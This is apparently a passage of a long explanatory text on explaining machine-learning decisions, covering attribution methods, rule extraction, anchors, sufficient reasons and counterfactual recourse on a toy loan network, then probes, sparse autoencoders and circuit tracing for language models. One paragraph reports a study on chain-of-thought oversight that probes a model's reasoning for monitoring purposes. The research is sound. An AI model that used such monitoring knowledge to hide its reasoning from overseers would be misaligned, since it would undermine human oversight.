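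DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it divides up the difference between the network's output and its output for a baseline input. With the all-zero baseline it gives A the same 3, 2 and −3. Ancona and colleagues found that it usually approximated integrated gradients well and ran faster, but failed on networks that multiply signals together. Sundararajan and colleagues object that both DeepLIFT and relevance propagation can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input.

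### Grad-CAM

Ancona and colleagues observed that gradient-based heat maps of a large image network were noisy at the level of single pixels. Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, produces smoother maps by working on larger regions. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps, or grids that record how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. It usually works on the last convolutional layer:

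1. Choose a class, such as "cat", and calculate the gradient of its score for every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients within each map to get one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results and replace negative values with zero.
4. Stretch the resulting grid over the original picture.

As a formula, heat map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is a feature map and wₖ is its average gradient.

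If the maps are 7 by 7 cells and the picture is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The result can show that the network responded to the region around the cat's head, but not which whiskers mattered. Step 3 discards negative values, so the result also hides regions that counted against the class. Grad-CAM uses no baseline, and its values do not sum to the output. The loan network has no grid, so Grad-CAM cannot explain A's score.

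### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only a model's answers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Create variants by leaving out random parts, and record the model's output for each.
3. Give more weight to variants that are closer to the original.
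4. Fit a simple weighted sum, g, to the outputs, using only a limited number of parts. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

where z is a variant, D is its distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

With only eight possible applicants, LIME can use all of them. If it counts them equally, the best fit gives A's income, job and debt weights of 3, 2 and −3. If it counts only A and the three applicants who differ from A in one input, the weights are 4, 3 and −3. Neighbourhoods between these two extremes give income and job weights in between. For example, with σ = 1 and D² equal to the number of changed inputs, income gets about 3.46 and the job 2.46.

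LIME can expose faults that test accuracy does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who saw this would know that the classifier was unlikely to work on messages from elsewhere.

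Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has limits. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", leaving out patches cannot reveal the reason. A weighted sum may fit badly if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took them about ten minutes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's own fitting process.

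### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows from game theory, which has a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player receives the average amount they add, over every order in which the players could join. In SHAP the players are the inputs and the payoff is the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula in this form:

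φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that excludes i. Here, n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present.

For A's income there are four such sets. Missing inputs take the value 0 here:

| Inputs already present | Score without income | Score with income | Change | Weight |
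|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Job | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1/6 |
| Debt | −3 | −1 | 2 | 1/6 |
| Job and debt | −2 | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 3. The same calculation gives 2 for the job and −3 for debt, so income and job share the 2 interaction points equally.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a constant plus one score per input, only Shapley values have local accuracy, missingness and consistency together. Local accuracy means that the constant and the scores sum to the output. Missingness means that an absent input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, that input's score does not fall. The equal-weight LIME fit lacks local accuracy. It has the same three weights as SHAP but a constant of −0.5, so it predicts a score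 of 1.5 for A instead of 2.

Integrated gradients also has a uniqueness proof, yet it can disagree with Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input at 1, because it is the smaller one along the entire path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can raise the output without the other. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Each proof shows that a method follows from particular assumptions, so users still have to decide which assumptions suit them.

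The number of input sets doubles with every added input, so exact SHAP values are out of reach for most large models. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing them is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. One approximation averages over a random sample of orders. Kernel SHAP instead fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but with weights that lead to Shapley values:

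weight of a set with s inputs = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

C(n, s) is the number of sets of s inputs. The weight is infinite when all inputs are present or all are absent, so the fit must match the model exactly in those two cases. For the loan network, the other six cases each get a weight of 1/3.

Faster versions of SHAP exist for particular types of model. In a weighted sum with independent inputs, each SHAP value is the input's weight times the input's difference from its average. Deep SHAP combines values for small parts of a neural network by passing them backwards through the network, as DeepLIFT does. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees.

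### What it means to remove an input

A network with three inputs cannot run on two, so any method that removes an input has to put something in its place. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 methods that work by removal and found many different replacements:

| Method | What replaces a missing input |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, which blanks out one part at a time | Zero or a grey patch |
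| LIME for images | A default value, such as grey |
| LIME for tables | A randomly chosen different value |
| SHAP as originally defined | An average over values that are likely given the remaining inputs |
| Kernel SHAP | An average over values from the whole dataset |
| Tree SHAP | An average over the tree's branches, by how often the data follows each |

Integrated gradients also replaces inputs, but it changes them all together and gradually. Gradient times input, relevance propagation and Grad-CAM use the network's calculation for the original input, without replacing anything.

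Some replacements still reveal information about the feature they replace. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring a picture does not hide something as large as a mountain. LIME for tables never draws the original value, so the replacement still depends on it. For example, when LIME removes Applicant B's lack of a steady job, it replaces it with having one.

The choice matters most when inputs are correlated. Suppose half the bank's applicants have both a good income and a steady job, the other half have neither, and high debt is equally common in both groups. The average score is then 1, so A's contributions must sum to 1. Kernel SHAP gives 1.5 for income, 1 for the job and −1.5 for debt. It combines values freely, so it scores applicants with a good income but no steady job, who do not exist in the data. SHAP as originally defined uses only realistic combinations. It gives income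 and job 1.25 each because each can be inferred from the other, even though the network puts more weight on income.

Realistic combinations can give credit to inputs that the network ignores. If the bank also recorded a detail that the network ignored but that always matched income, the original definition would give this detail part of the credit, while Kernel SHAP would give it none. Kernel SHAP's replacement is therefore better for a bank that wants to know whether its network uses a prohibited input directly, although the network might still use other inputs that correlate with the prohibited one. Covert and colleagues favour realistic combinations because only these are consistent with the standard rules of probability, but they acknowledge that realistic combinations are hard to calculate and that other researchers see advantages in Kernel SHAP's approach.

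### Why the numbers differ

Each set of numbers for Applicant A is a correct answer to a particular question:

| Method | Income | Job | Debt | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4 | 3 | −3 | How steeply does the score respond to each input near A? |
| Occlusion with zeros | 4 | 3 | −3 | How much of A's score depends on this input alone? |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, baseline (0,0,0) | 3 | 2 | −3 | Why does A's score differ from that of someone with none of the three? |
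| The same methods, baseline (1,0,0) | 0 | 3 | −3 | Why does it differ from that of someone with only a good income? |
| Shapley, average of the eight kinds of applicant | 1.75 | 1.25 | −1.5 | Why does it differ from the average score? |
| LIME, all eight cases equal | 3 | 2 | −3 | Which weights fit the network best overall? |
| LIME, A and the three nearest cases | 4 | 3 | −3 | Which weights fit it best near A? |

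Three numbers are not enough to answer all of these questions. A's score would fall by 4 without the good income, by 3 without the job, and by 5 without both. Contributions of 4 and 3 would match the single changes but wrongly predict a fall of 7 without both, and any contributions that sum to 5 must be wrong about at least one of the single changes. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that the methods they studied can correctly describe the removal of every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves like a weighted sum. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) adds that gradient-based methods generally fail to capture conflicts between features.

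Two attribution methods can rank inputs differently even when the model is just a weighted sum. Ancona and colleagues imagine a person whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient ranks the second investment higher because an extra dollar there adds more to the final capital. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000. Gradient times input measures these contributions, so it ranks the first higher.

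Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, amount to fitting a weighted sum to the model. The methods differ in which variants of the input they use and how they measure error. Han and colleagues also proved that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other, unless the model is as simple as the explanation. For example, the LIME fit to A and the three nearest applicants is exact for those four but predicts −2 for the applicant (0,0,0), whose real score is 0. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood.

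An analyst could choose a baseline to get a convenient answer. With the baseline (1,0,0), income gets zero attribution in A's explanation because A and the baseline have the same income. Likewise, if the baseline for an image is all black, integrated gradients gives black pixels zero attribution, even if the network recognised a black shape.

Sundararajan and colleagues reply that people also assign blame by comparison, imagining what would have happened without the cause. They recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no information, such as a black image. Both properties matter, because an imperceptibly altered photograph of a microscope could score zero for "elephant", and attributions computed with it as the baseline might reflect features of the microscope picture. Another option is to use many baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the contributions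 then sum to the difference between the output for the input and the average output for the baselines.

A neutral baseline is not always the most useful one. The applicant (0,0,0) would also be refused a loan, so comparing A with that applicant does little to explain A's refusal. If A is instead compared with (1,1,0), the only kind of applicant the bank approves, the contributions are 0 for income, 0 for the job and −3 for debt, which shows that debt is the obstacle. A bank that publishes attributions should therefore name its baseline and explain the choice.

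### Do attention weights explain an output?

Many language networks use attention, a mechanism that combines information from different words. It gives each word a weight, usually between 0 and 1, and adds up the words' internal representations in proportion to those weights. A reader might treat the weights as attributions and assume that a word with a weight of 0.8 contributed most of the output.

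Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that attention leaves out other routes through a network. If the network also has a memory, for example, a word can influence the output through the memory even when its attention weight is low. The weight also does not show whether a word raised or lowered the output, because that depends on how later layers use the representation.

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a network's predictions became explicit in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network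 unchanged, so a trained network might never produce such weights. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

Both sides of the debate over attention weights have a point, because they want different things from an explanation. The weights accurately show one step of the calculation, so a developer can use them to see how the network combined its representations. However, they do not reliably measure how much each word contributed to the output. An attribution method that covers the whole network is better suited to that.

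### Use and improvements by 2026

Feature attribution is still a common choice. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanation methods, and 24 of them (70.6%) had used feature attribution in a recent project. They named 16 techniques. The sample was small and mostly academics, so these figures are weak evidence of how common each method is in industry.

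People often choose a method for convenience. About 53% of the respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented and 47% because it was popular, while 29% cited rigorous research. About a quarter reported difficulty with unclear parameter choices. Users who accept a package's default baseline or neighbourhood also let it determine which question the explanation answers, perhaps without noticing.

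The methods have become faster and apply to more models. Tree SHAP made Shapley values practical to compute for large collections of decision trees, and researchers have found more accurate ways to approximate them when inputs are correlated. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Reduan Achtibat and colleagues extended relevance propagation to the attention layers of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* extends integrated gradients from single outputs to whole datasets. Even with these improvements, the methods still require a choice of comparison, which depends on what the user wants to know.

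## Can a network's decision be restated as rules or as a change that would reverse it?

Applicant A cannot work out from a contribution of −3 for debt what rule the loan network follows or how to get the loan. Rule extraction restates a whole network as if-then rules. Anchors and sufficient reasons give a rule for a single decision, and counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have reversed it. Software can prove some of these explanations correct for small networks, but for large ones researchers have to rely on samples.

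### Extracting rules from a network

Decompositional methods read the values of a network's units, while pedagogical methods use only its inputs and outputs. The loan network is small enough to decompose by hand. When the hidden unit is 0, the score is at most 2 and the network rejects the application. When the hidden unit is 1, the score is 2 if the applicant has high debt and 5 otherwise. The network therefore approves the application if the hidden unit is 1 and debt is not high. The hidden unit is 1 only for applicants with both a good income and a steady job, so the loan rule is to approve applicants who have a good income, a steady job and debt that is not high.

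TREPAN, a pedagogical method from the 1990s, builds a decision tree by querying the network. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe these steps:

1. Have the network label all the training examples, and start with a tree that has no questions.
2. Find the branch where another question could most improve agreement with the network. For each branch, multiply the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree, and choose the highest result.
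3. Collect at least 1,000 examples for that branch. If the training data has too few, generate new ones that meet the branch's conditions and have the network label them.
4. Choose the yes/no question that best separates the network's answers, then try adding conditions to it. The result may have the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?"
5. Stop extending a branch when the network very probably gives nearly all its cases the same answer. Stop altogether at a set size, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

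For the loan network, one question would be enough: does the applicant have a good income, a steady job and no high debt?

An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples to work with at each deeper level of the tree, whereas TREPAN can always generate more. But TREPAN draws each input's value separately, so, like Kernel SHAP, it may query the network about combinations of values that never occur.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer. The last column gives the share of test cases on which the tree and the network agreed.

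| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, and smaller. For protein-coding DNA they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155.

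Deeper networks are harder to decompose. According to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), most extraction methods are designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. Some decompositional methods work backwards one layer at a time, replacing each condition with rules about the layer before. These replacements combine, so the number of rules can grow exponentially.

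*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presents ECLAIRE, a method that avoids this growth. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's answer from the values in that layer. It then learns to predict, directly from the original inputs, when all of a rule's conditions hold together. The final rules decide by majority vote.

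ECLAIRE matched a breast cancer network's decisions on 94.7% of cases with about 48 rules. It matched those of a particle physics network with five hidden layers on 94.6%, but needed almost 1,500 rules, far too many for a person to follow.

Reading the hidden layers helped most on an artificial task with ten inputs, where the answer depended on whether exactly one of the first two was above 0.5. A tree learner that used only the network's answers found no useful rule and agreed with the network 53% of the time. ECLAIRE, which also uses the hidden layers, agreed 91.4% of the time, but it needed 87 rules on average, although two rules and a default answer would describe the task. On a task with the 26 letters of the alphabet, ECLAIRE agreed with the network in only 55.7% of cases, compared with 60.3% for the simpler tree learner.

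### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is the share of cases on which extracted rules and the network give the same answer. It is narrower than faithfulness because it covers only the answers.

Fidelity also differs from accuracy. On the DNA promoter task, TREPAN's trees were only 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks, yet the trees and networks disagreed on 14.3% of cases. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which presents a method for extracting rules as an answer set program, treats similar accuracy as a sign of high fidelity. In its best configuration, accuracy was 96.3% for the network and 94% for the rules. On the same test cases, fidelity could then be anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7%.

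A rule can have high fidelity and still be wrong about everyone in a small group. Suppose a method extracts the rule "approve if income is good and debt is not high", which ignores whether the applicant has a steady job. The rule disagrees with the loan network only about applicants with a good income, no steady job and no high debt. If they make up 2% of applicants, the rule's fidelity is 98%, even though it is wrong about all of them.

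The same rule correctly predicts Applicant B's refusal but wrongly implies that B could get the loan just by paying off the debt. The network would still refuse B, who has no steady job. This case counts as a success for fidelity, which measures only whether the rule's decisions match the network's.

High fidelity is also easy to achieve when one answer is much more common than the others. A rule that refuses every applicant, for example, matches seven of the loan network's eight decisions.

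Researchers have begun extracting rules from language models. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) adapts the idea behind TREPAN to study gender bias in models based on BERT, an earlier type of language model. It uses statistical theory to estimate how many examples a reliable tree needs, but the guarantee covers the average error, not any particular case. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025), rules extracted from one language model that judged other systems' outputs had 71% to 98% fidelity, depending on the dataset.

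Proving that a rule has no exceptions is much harder than measuring how often it agrees with the network on average. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the problem is co-NP-hard for networks built from max(0, x) units, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule for one decision that almost always holds for similar inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, designed it partly to fix a weakness of LIME, their earlier method, which does not show which other cases its weights apply to. Their condition for an anchor is

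P(f(z) = f(x)) ≥ τ, for random variants z that satisfy the anchor

Here x is the original input, f(x) is the model's answer and τ is the required precision, set at 0.95. Coverage is the share of all variants that satisfy the anchor.

The search adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most promising rules at each stage. It samples variants until it can identify with confidence which rules are precise enough, then returns the one with the highest coverage. In one model of loan outcomes, a credit score of 649 or less was an anchor for predicting a bad loan.

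"High debt" is an anchor for Applicant A's refusal, with a precision of 100%. But whether a rule counts as an anchor depends on who else applies. If 96% of applicants with a good income had high debt or no steady job, "good income" would also be an anchor for A's refusal. That rule would predict the network's answers well, even though a good income is an absurd reason to refuse someone.

Anchors can also be long. One anchor for a borderline income prediction had nine conditions, including the person's country, race, age and occupation. It showed little except that the case was close to the decision boundary.

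Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's answers after seeing its explanations, and to answer only when very confident. On census data about income, those who saw one anchor were right every time but answered only 43% of the questions. Those who saw one LIME explanation answered 89% and were right 68% of the time. On data about reoffending, however, both groups were right about 98% of the time after one explanation, and the LIME group answered more than twice as many questions.

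Two anchors can contradict each other by applying to the same input but predicting different outcomes, which Ribeiro and colleagues thought possible but unlikely. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, repeated the original setup with four types of model on three datasets and found contradictions in all 12 combinations. For a neural network trained on lending data, they found 66 contradictory pairs, or 1.07% of the pairs that predicted different outcomes. They checked only whether an applicant could logically match both anchors, so some of these conflicts may never arise in practice.

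### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of input values, with no unnecessary values, that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. Unlike an anchor, it has no exceptions. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find one with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. They translate the network into constraints that require each hidden unit to output its weighted sum if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

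The procedure starts with all the input values fixed and tries to release them one at a time. For Applicant A:

1. Release income. Anyone with a steady job and high debt is refused, so income stays free.
2. Release the job as well. Anyone with high debt is refused, so the job stays free too.
3. Release debt. An applicant with a good income, a steady job and no high debt is approved, so debt has to stay fixed.

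High debt is therefore the only sufficient reason for A's refusal. B's refusal has two, because either high debt or the lack of a steady job is enough. The procedure finds only one of them, depending on the order of its checks. For example, if it releases the job before the debt, it returns "high debt".

A single sufficient reason can therefore mislead B just as the MYCIN-style trace did by mentioning only the job. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) shows how to represent all the sufficient reasons for a decision compactly as a logic circuit, but the classifier must first be available in a suitable logical form.

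The main limitation is network size. The procedure needs one check per input, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that each check is an NP-complete problem. It proposes starting with a smaller version of the network, built so that any reason sufficient for the smaller version is also sufficient for the original. Such a reason may include unnecessary values, so the method gradually restores detail to the network to remove them.

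*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of checks for networks that process each input separately and add up the results, but the checks "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models".

Experiments published in November 2026 show what size of network solvers can handle routinely. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, explained 3,755 predictions by networks with 273 to 1,121 weights and constants. The reasons were long, averaging about 20 input values when the datasets averaged only 27 inputs. One likely cause is that a sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the remaining inputs, including unrealistic ones. Analysts can exclude impossible combinations, but only if someone specifies them.

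### How reasons and reversals are related

Sufficient reasons also determine which changes can reverse a decision. The decision cannot change while all the values in any one sufficient reason stay the same, so a reversing change must alter at least one value in every sufficient reason. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the minimal reversing sets, meaning those from which no value can be left out, are exactly the minimal sets that share a value with every sufficient reason. They also proved the converse, that the sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that share a value with every reversing set.

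| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Smallest reversing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse | High debt | Lower the debt |
| B | Refuse | High debt; or no steady job | Lower the debt and get a steady job |
| Good income, steady job, no high debt | Approve | All three values together | Lose the income; or lose the job; or take on high debt |
| B, if the bank approved scores of 2 or more | Refuse | High debt and no steady job together | Lower the debt; or get a steady job |

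Under the bank's actual threshold of 3, each of B's two reasons is enough for a refusal on its own, so B has to deal with both. Under the lower threshold, a refusal requires both reasons, so B can change either one.

*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives a larger example of a university rejecting an applicant. One sufficient reason for the rejection is a low test score, medium grades and a failed interview, and the other is a failed essay and the failed interview. Because the interview appears in both, a better interview alone could reverse the decision. Otherwise the applicant would need a better essay and either a higher test score or better grades.

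### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the change itself, for example "if your debt had not been high, the bank would have approved the loan". It suits people who want to know why they got one outcome instead of another. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2018) proposed finding such a change by choosing the input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

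The first part measures how far the output f(x′) is from the desired output y′. The second measures how far the new input x′ is from the original input x. The weight λ controls how much the first part counts, and the search raises it until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

For the loan network, let f be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let the distance be the number of changed inputs. Leaving A's inputs unchanged gives a total of λ. Changing only the debt leads to approval and a total of 1, so the search picks this change when λ is above 1. For B, changing only the debt or only the job still leads to refusal, so the total is λ + 1. Changing both leads to approval and a total of 2, so the search picks both changes when λ is above 2.

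Minimising distance can still produce a long list of changes. In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues tested Wachter's method on the small networks described above. Wachter's method found a valid change for 89% of the predictions, altering 20 inputs on average. Their own solver-based method found one for every prediction and altered about two inputs. Counting altered inputs puts Wachter's method at a disadvantage, because it is designed to keep the total change small, which can mean slight adjustments to many inputs. But a bank customer would find 20 slight adjustments hard to use.

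The solver-based method also identifies which other inputs must stay the same. For A, these would be income and job. This matters if A considers leaving a steady job for temporary work that would pay off the debt faster.

### Choosing a useful change

The smallest change that reverses a decision may describe a person who could not exist. For an image, it may be a set of pixel changes too faint to see, which explains nothing to a person. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real data. Developers can encourage this by adding a penalty for unusual inputs, or by writing rules that exclude impossible ones. Siala and colleagues give the example of a rule that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above 50,000.

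A plausible change may still be impossible for the person to make. Many applicants are ten years younger than A, but A cannot become younger. An actionable counterfactual changes only inputs the person can change, and only in a possible direction. Developers can hold inputs such as age and past defaults constant, and penalize difficult changes more heavily. But they rarely know an individual's circumstances. Getting a steady job may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another who cares for a relative.

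Changing one input can also change others. If A works fewer hours to study for a better job, A's income may fall and debt may rise. A method that treats the inputs as independent would miss these effects.

Often, many equally small changes would each reverse a decision. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list all of them for tree ensembles, measuring size by the number of inputs changed. Half of the cases they completed had 19 or more such changes, and one had 17,697. They stopped the search in 428 of the 3,755 cases because it took more than five minutes.

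Whoever chooses among these answers has some power over the applicant. With a threshold of 2, the bank could truthfully tell B that lowering the debt would reverse the decision, or that finding a steady job would, but B might find one much easier than the other. The bank could also choose the change that is least embarrassing to itself, for example by avoiding an input that looks discriminatory. Offering several changes gives B more choice, although a list of thousands would be too long to read.

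### What happens when the model changes

Recourse is a person's ability to get a better decision by changing their inputs. A counterfactual shows how to do this only for the current model, so the advice may no longer work if a bank retrains its model before the applicant can act on it.

Suppose the bank measures debt on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for A's present debt, and the network otherwise stays the same. A's score is then 5 − 3D, where D is the debt. The score reaches the threshold of 3 when D is two-thirds, so the nearest change is to pay off a third of the debt. A does this over the following year, but meanwhile the bank retrains the network, which changes the weight for debt from −3 to −3.5. A's new score is 5 − 3.5 × 2/3, or about 2.67, so the bank refuses again.

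The nearest change is especially fragile because it leaves the applicant at the decision boundary. If A had paid off half the debt, the score would have been 3.25 and the bank would have approved the loan.

In 2021, Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Himabindu Lakkaraju proposed searching for changes that still work if the model shifts in the worst way within a chosen range. If the bank allowed for a debt weight as low as −3.5, it would advise A to pay off about 43% of the debt instead of 33%. A would have to pay more for a more reliable target, and the advice could still fail if the model changed by more than the bank had allowed for.

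Applicants' responses can cause such shifts. If many applicants move debts into a relative's name, their recorded debt falls but their risk may not. Recorded debt then predicts defaults less well, and a retrained network may rely more on other inputs.

The bank could instead promise to judge A by the old model for a year. This would fully protect A from retraining, but the bank might then have to lend to someone who seems unlikely to repay, based on its newer data.

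### Systems that combine networks and rules

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules, so an explanation may be exact for one part of the system and uncertain for another. In one common design, a network interprets raw data and rules make the decision. A bank might use a network to check scanned payslips for evidence of a steady job, and then apply its two lending rules. A rule trace would show exactly how "no steady job" led to B's refusal, but not why the network read B's payslips that way. Explaining that would require an attribution method or a person checking the documents. If the network misread the payslips, the decision would be wrong even though the trace was faithful.

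*IDSForge* (2026) describes a system for detecting attacks on computer networks in which a neural network generates rules and only those rules classify the traffic. The system accepts traffic that satisfies any rule and flags traffic that violates all of them as malicious. The explanation for accepted traffic is the matching rule, and for flagged traffic it is the conditions violated in the nearest rule. These explanations are exact because the system uses the same rules to decide. The distance to the nearest rule is also the smallest change that would reverse a malicious verdict. The explanation does not cover why the neural network generated those particular rules.

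Other systems build the rules into the network. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes KBANN, an early method that put expert rules into a network, refined them through training and extracted the updated rules. Experts could compare the original and extracted rules to see what training had changed, but the extraction was approximate.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* proposes networks whose units correspond to operations in a logic where statements can be partly true. If every unit meets certain conditions, the trained network can be read exactly as a formula. Otherwise, the method simplifies the formula and measures how closely it matches the network. An exact formula shows exactly what the network computes, but it could still contain a misleading pattern, like the rule that linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

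## How are large language models explained?

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs its whole network again for each one. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan files and write the decision letters. If a file has 3,000 tokens and the letter has 400, an attribution method could score every token in the file for every token in the letter, but none of the resulting 1.2 million scores would explain the refusal of a loan as a whole. Rule extraction works best with a fixed list of inputs, which free text does not have. A search for counterfactuals might find that rewording one sentence reverses the decision, which would not help the applicant.

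Users can ask a language model to explain its output, and it will respond in fluent sentences. Researchers can therefore either study the network's internal calculations or treat the model's response as the explanation.

### Concept directions

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, one per unit. A single unit rarely stands for a single concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model spreads each concept across many units because it has to represent more concepts than it has units. A concept may still correspond to a particular combination of activations, called a direction.

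To find a direction, researchers collect texts with and without the concept. They then subtract one group's average activations from the other's, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the groups. If h is an activation and d is a direction of length 1, the product h·d measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers can test whether the model uses the direction by replacing this value with its average, m:

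h′ = h + (m − h·d)d

If the output changes more than it does for random directions, the concept probably played a part.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on the activations of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that was checking code for security flaws. The probes detected whether the model's reasoning included steps such as identifying a flaw, with average AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98. But a classifier given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected what the model had just read. In a better test, they removed the activation direction for identifying a flaw, which changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11. This suggests that the direction influences the answer, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.051).

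### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns its own set of directions, without labels. It rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum:

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each direction dᵢ, with its strength aᵢ, is called a feature. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

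The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero so that only a few features describe any one activation.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, 3 and 4, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild it exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third rebuilds it exactly on its own with a strength of 5, at a penalty of 5λ, so it scores better on the objective. Real autoencoders, like this example, have more features than the activation has numbers, in the hope of separating concepts that share units.

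Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. If those texts are all about Texas, they label the feature "Texas". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) work with 30 million features but concede that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

### Tracing an answer through the network

Circuit tracing connects features to show how a model reached an output. Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders. As *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) explains, an ordinary sparse autoencoder reproduces an activation, whereas a transcoder learns to produce the output of part of the network from its input. It can therefore stand in for that part. The procedure has five steps:

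1. Run the model on one prompt and replace its ordinary layers with transcoder features. Keep the attention weights from the original run, and add an error term wherever the replacement gives a different result.
2. For each pair of active features, multiply the first feature's activation by the weight that connects it to the second. This is gradient times input, applied between features. With the attention weights and a few other quantities fixed, the contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
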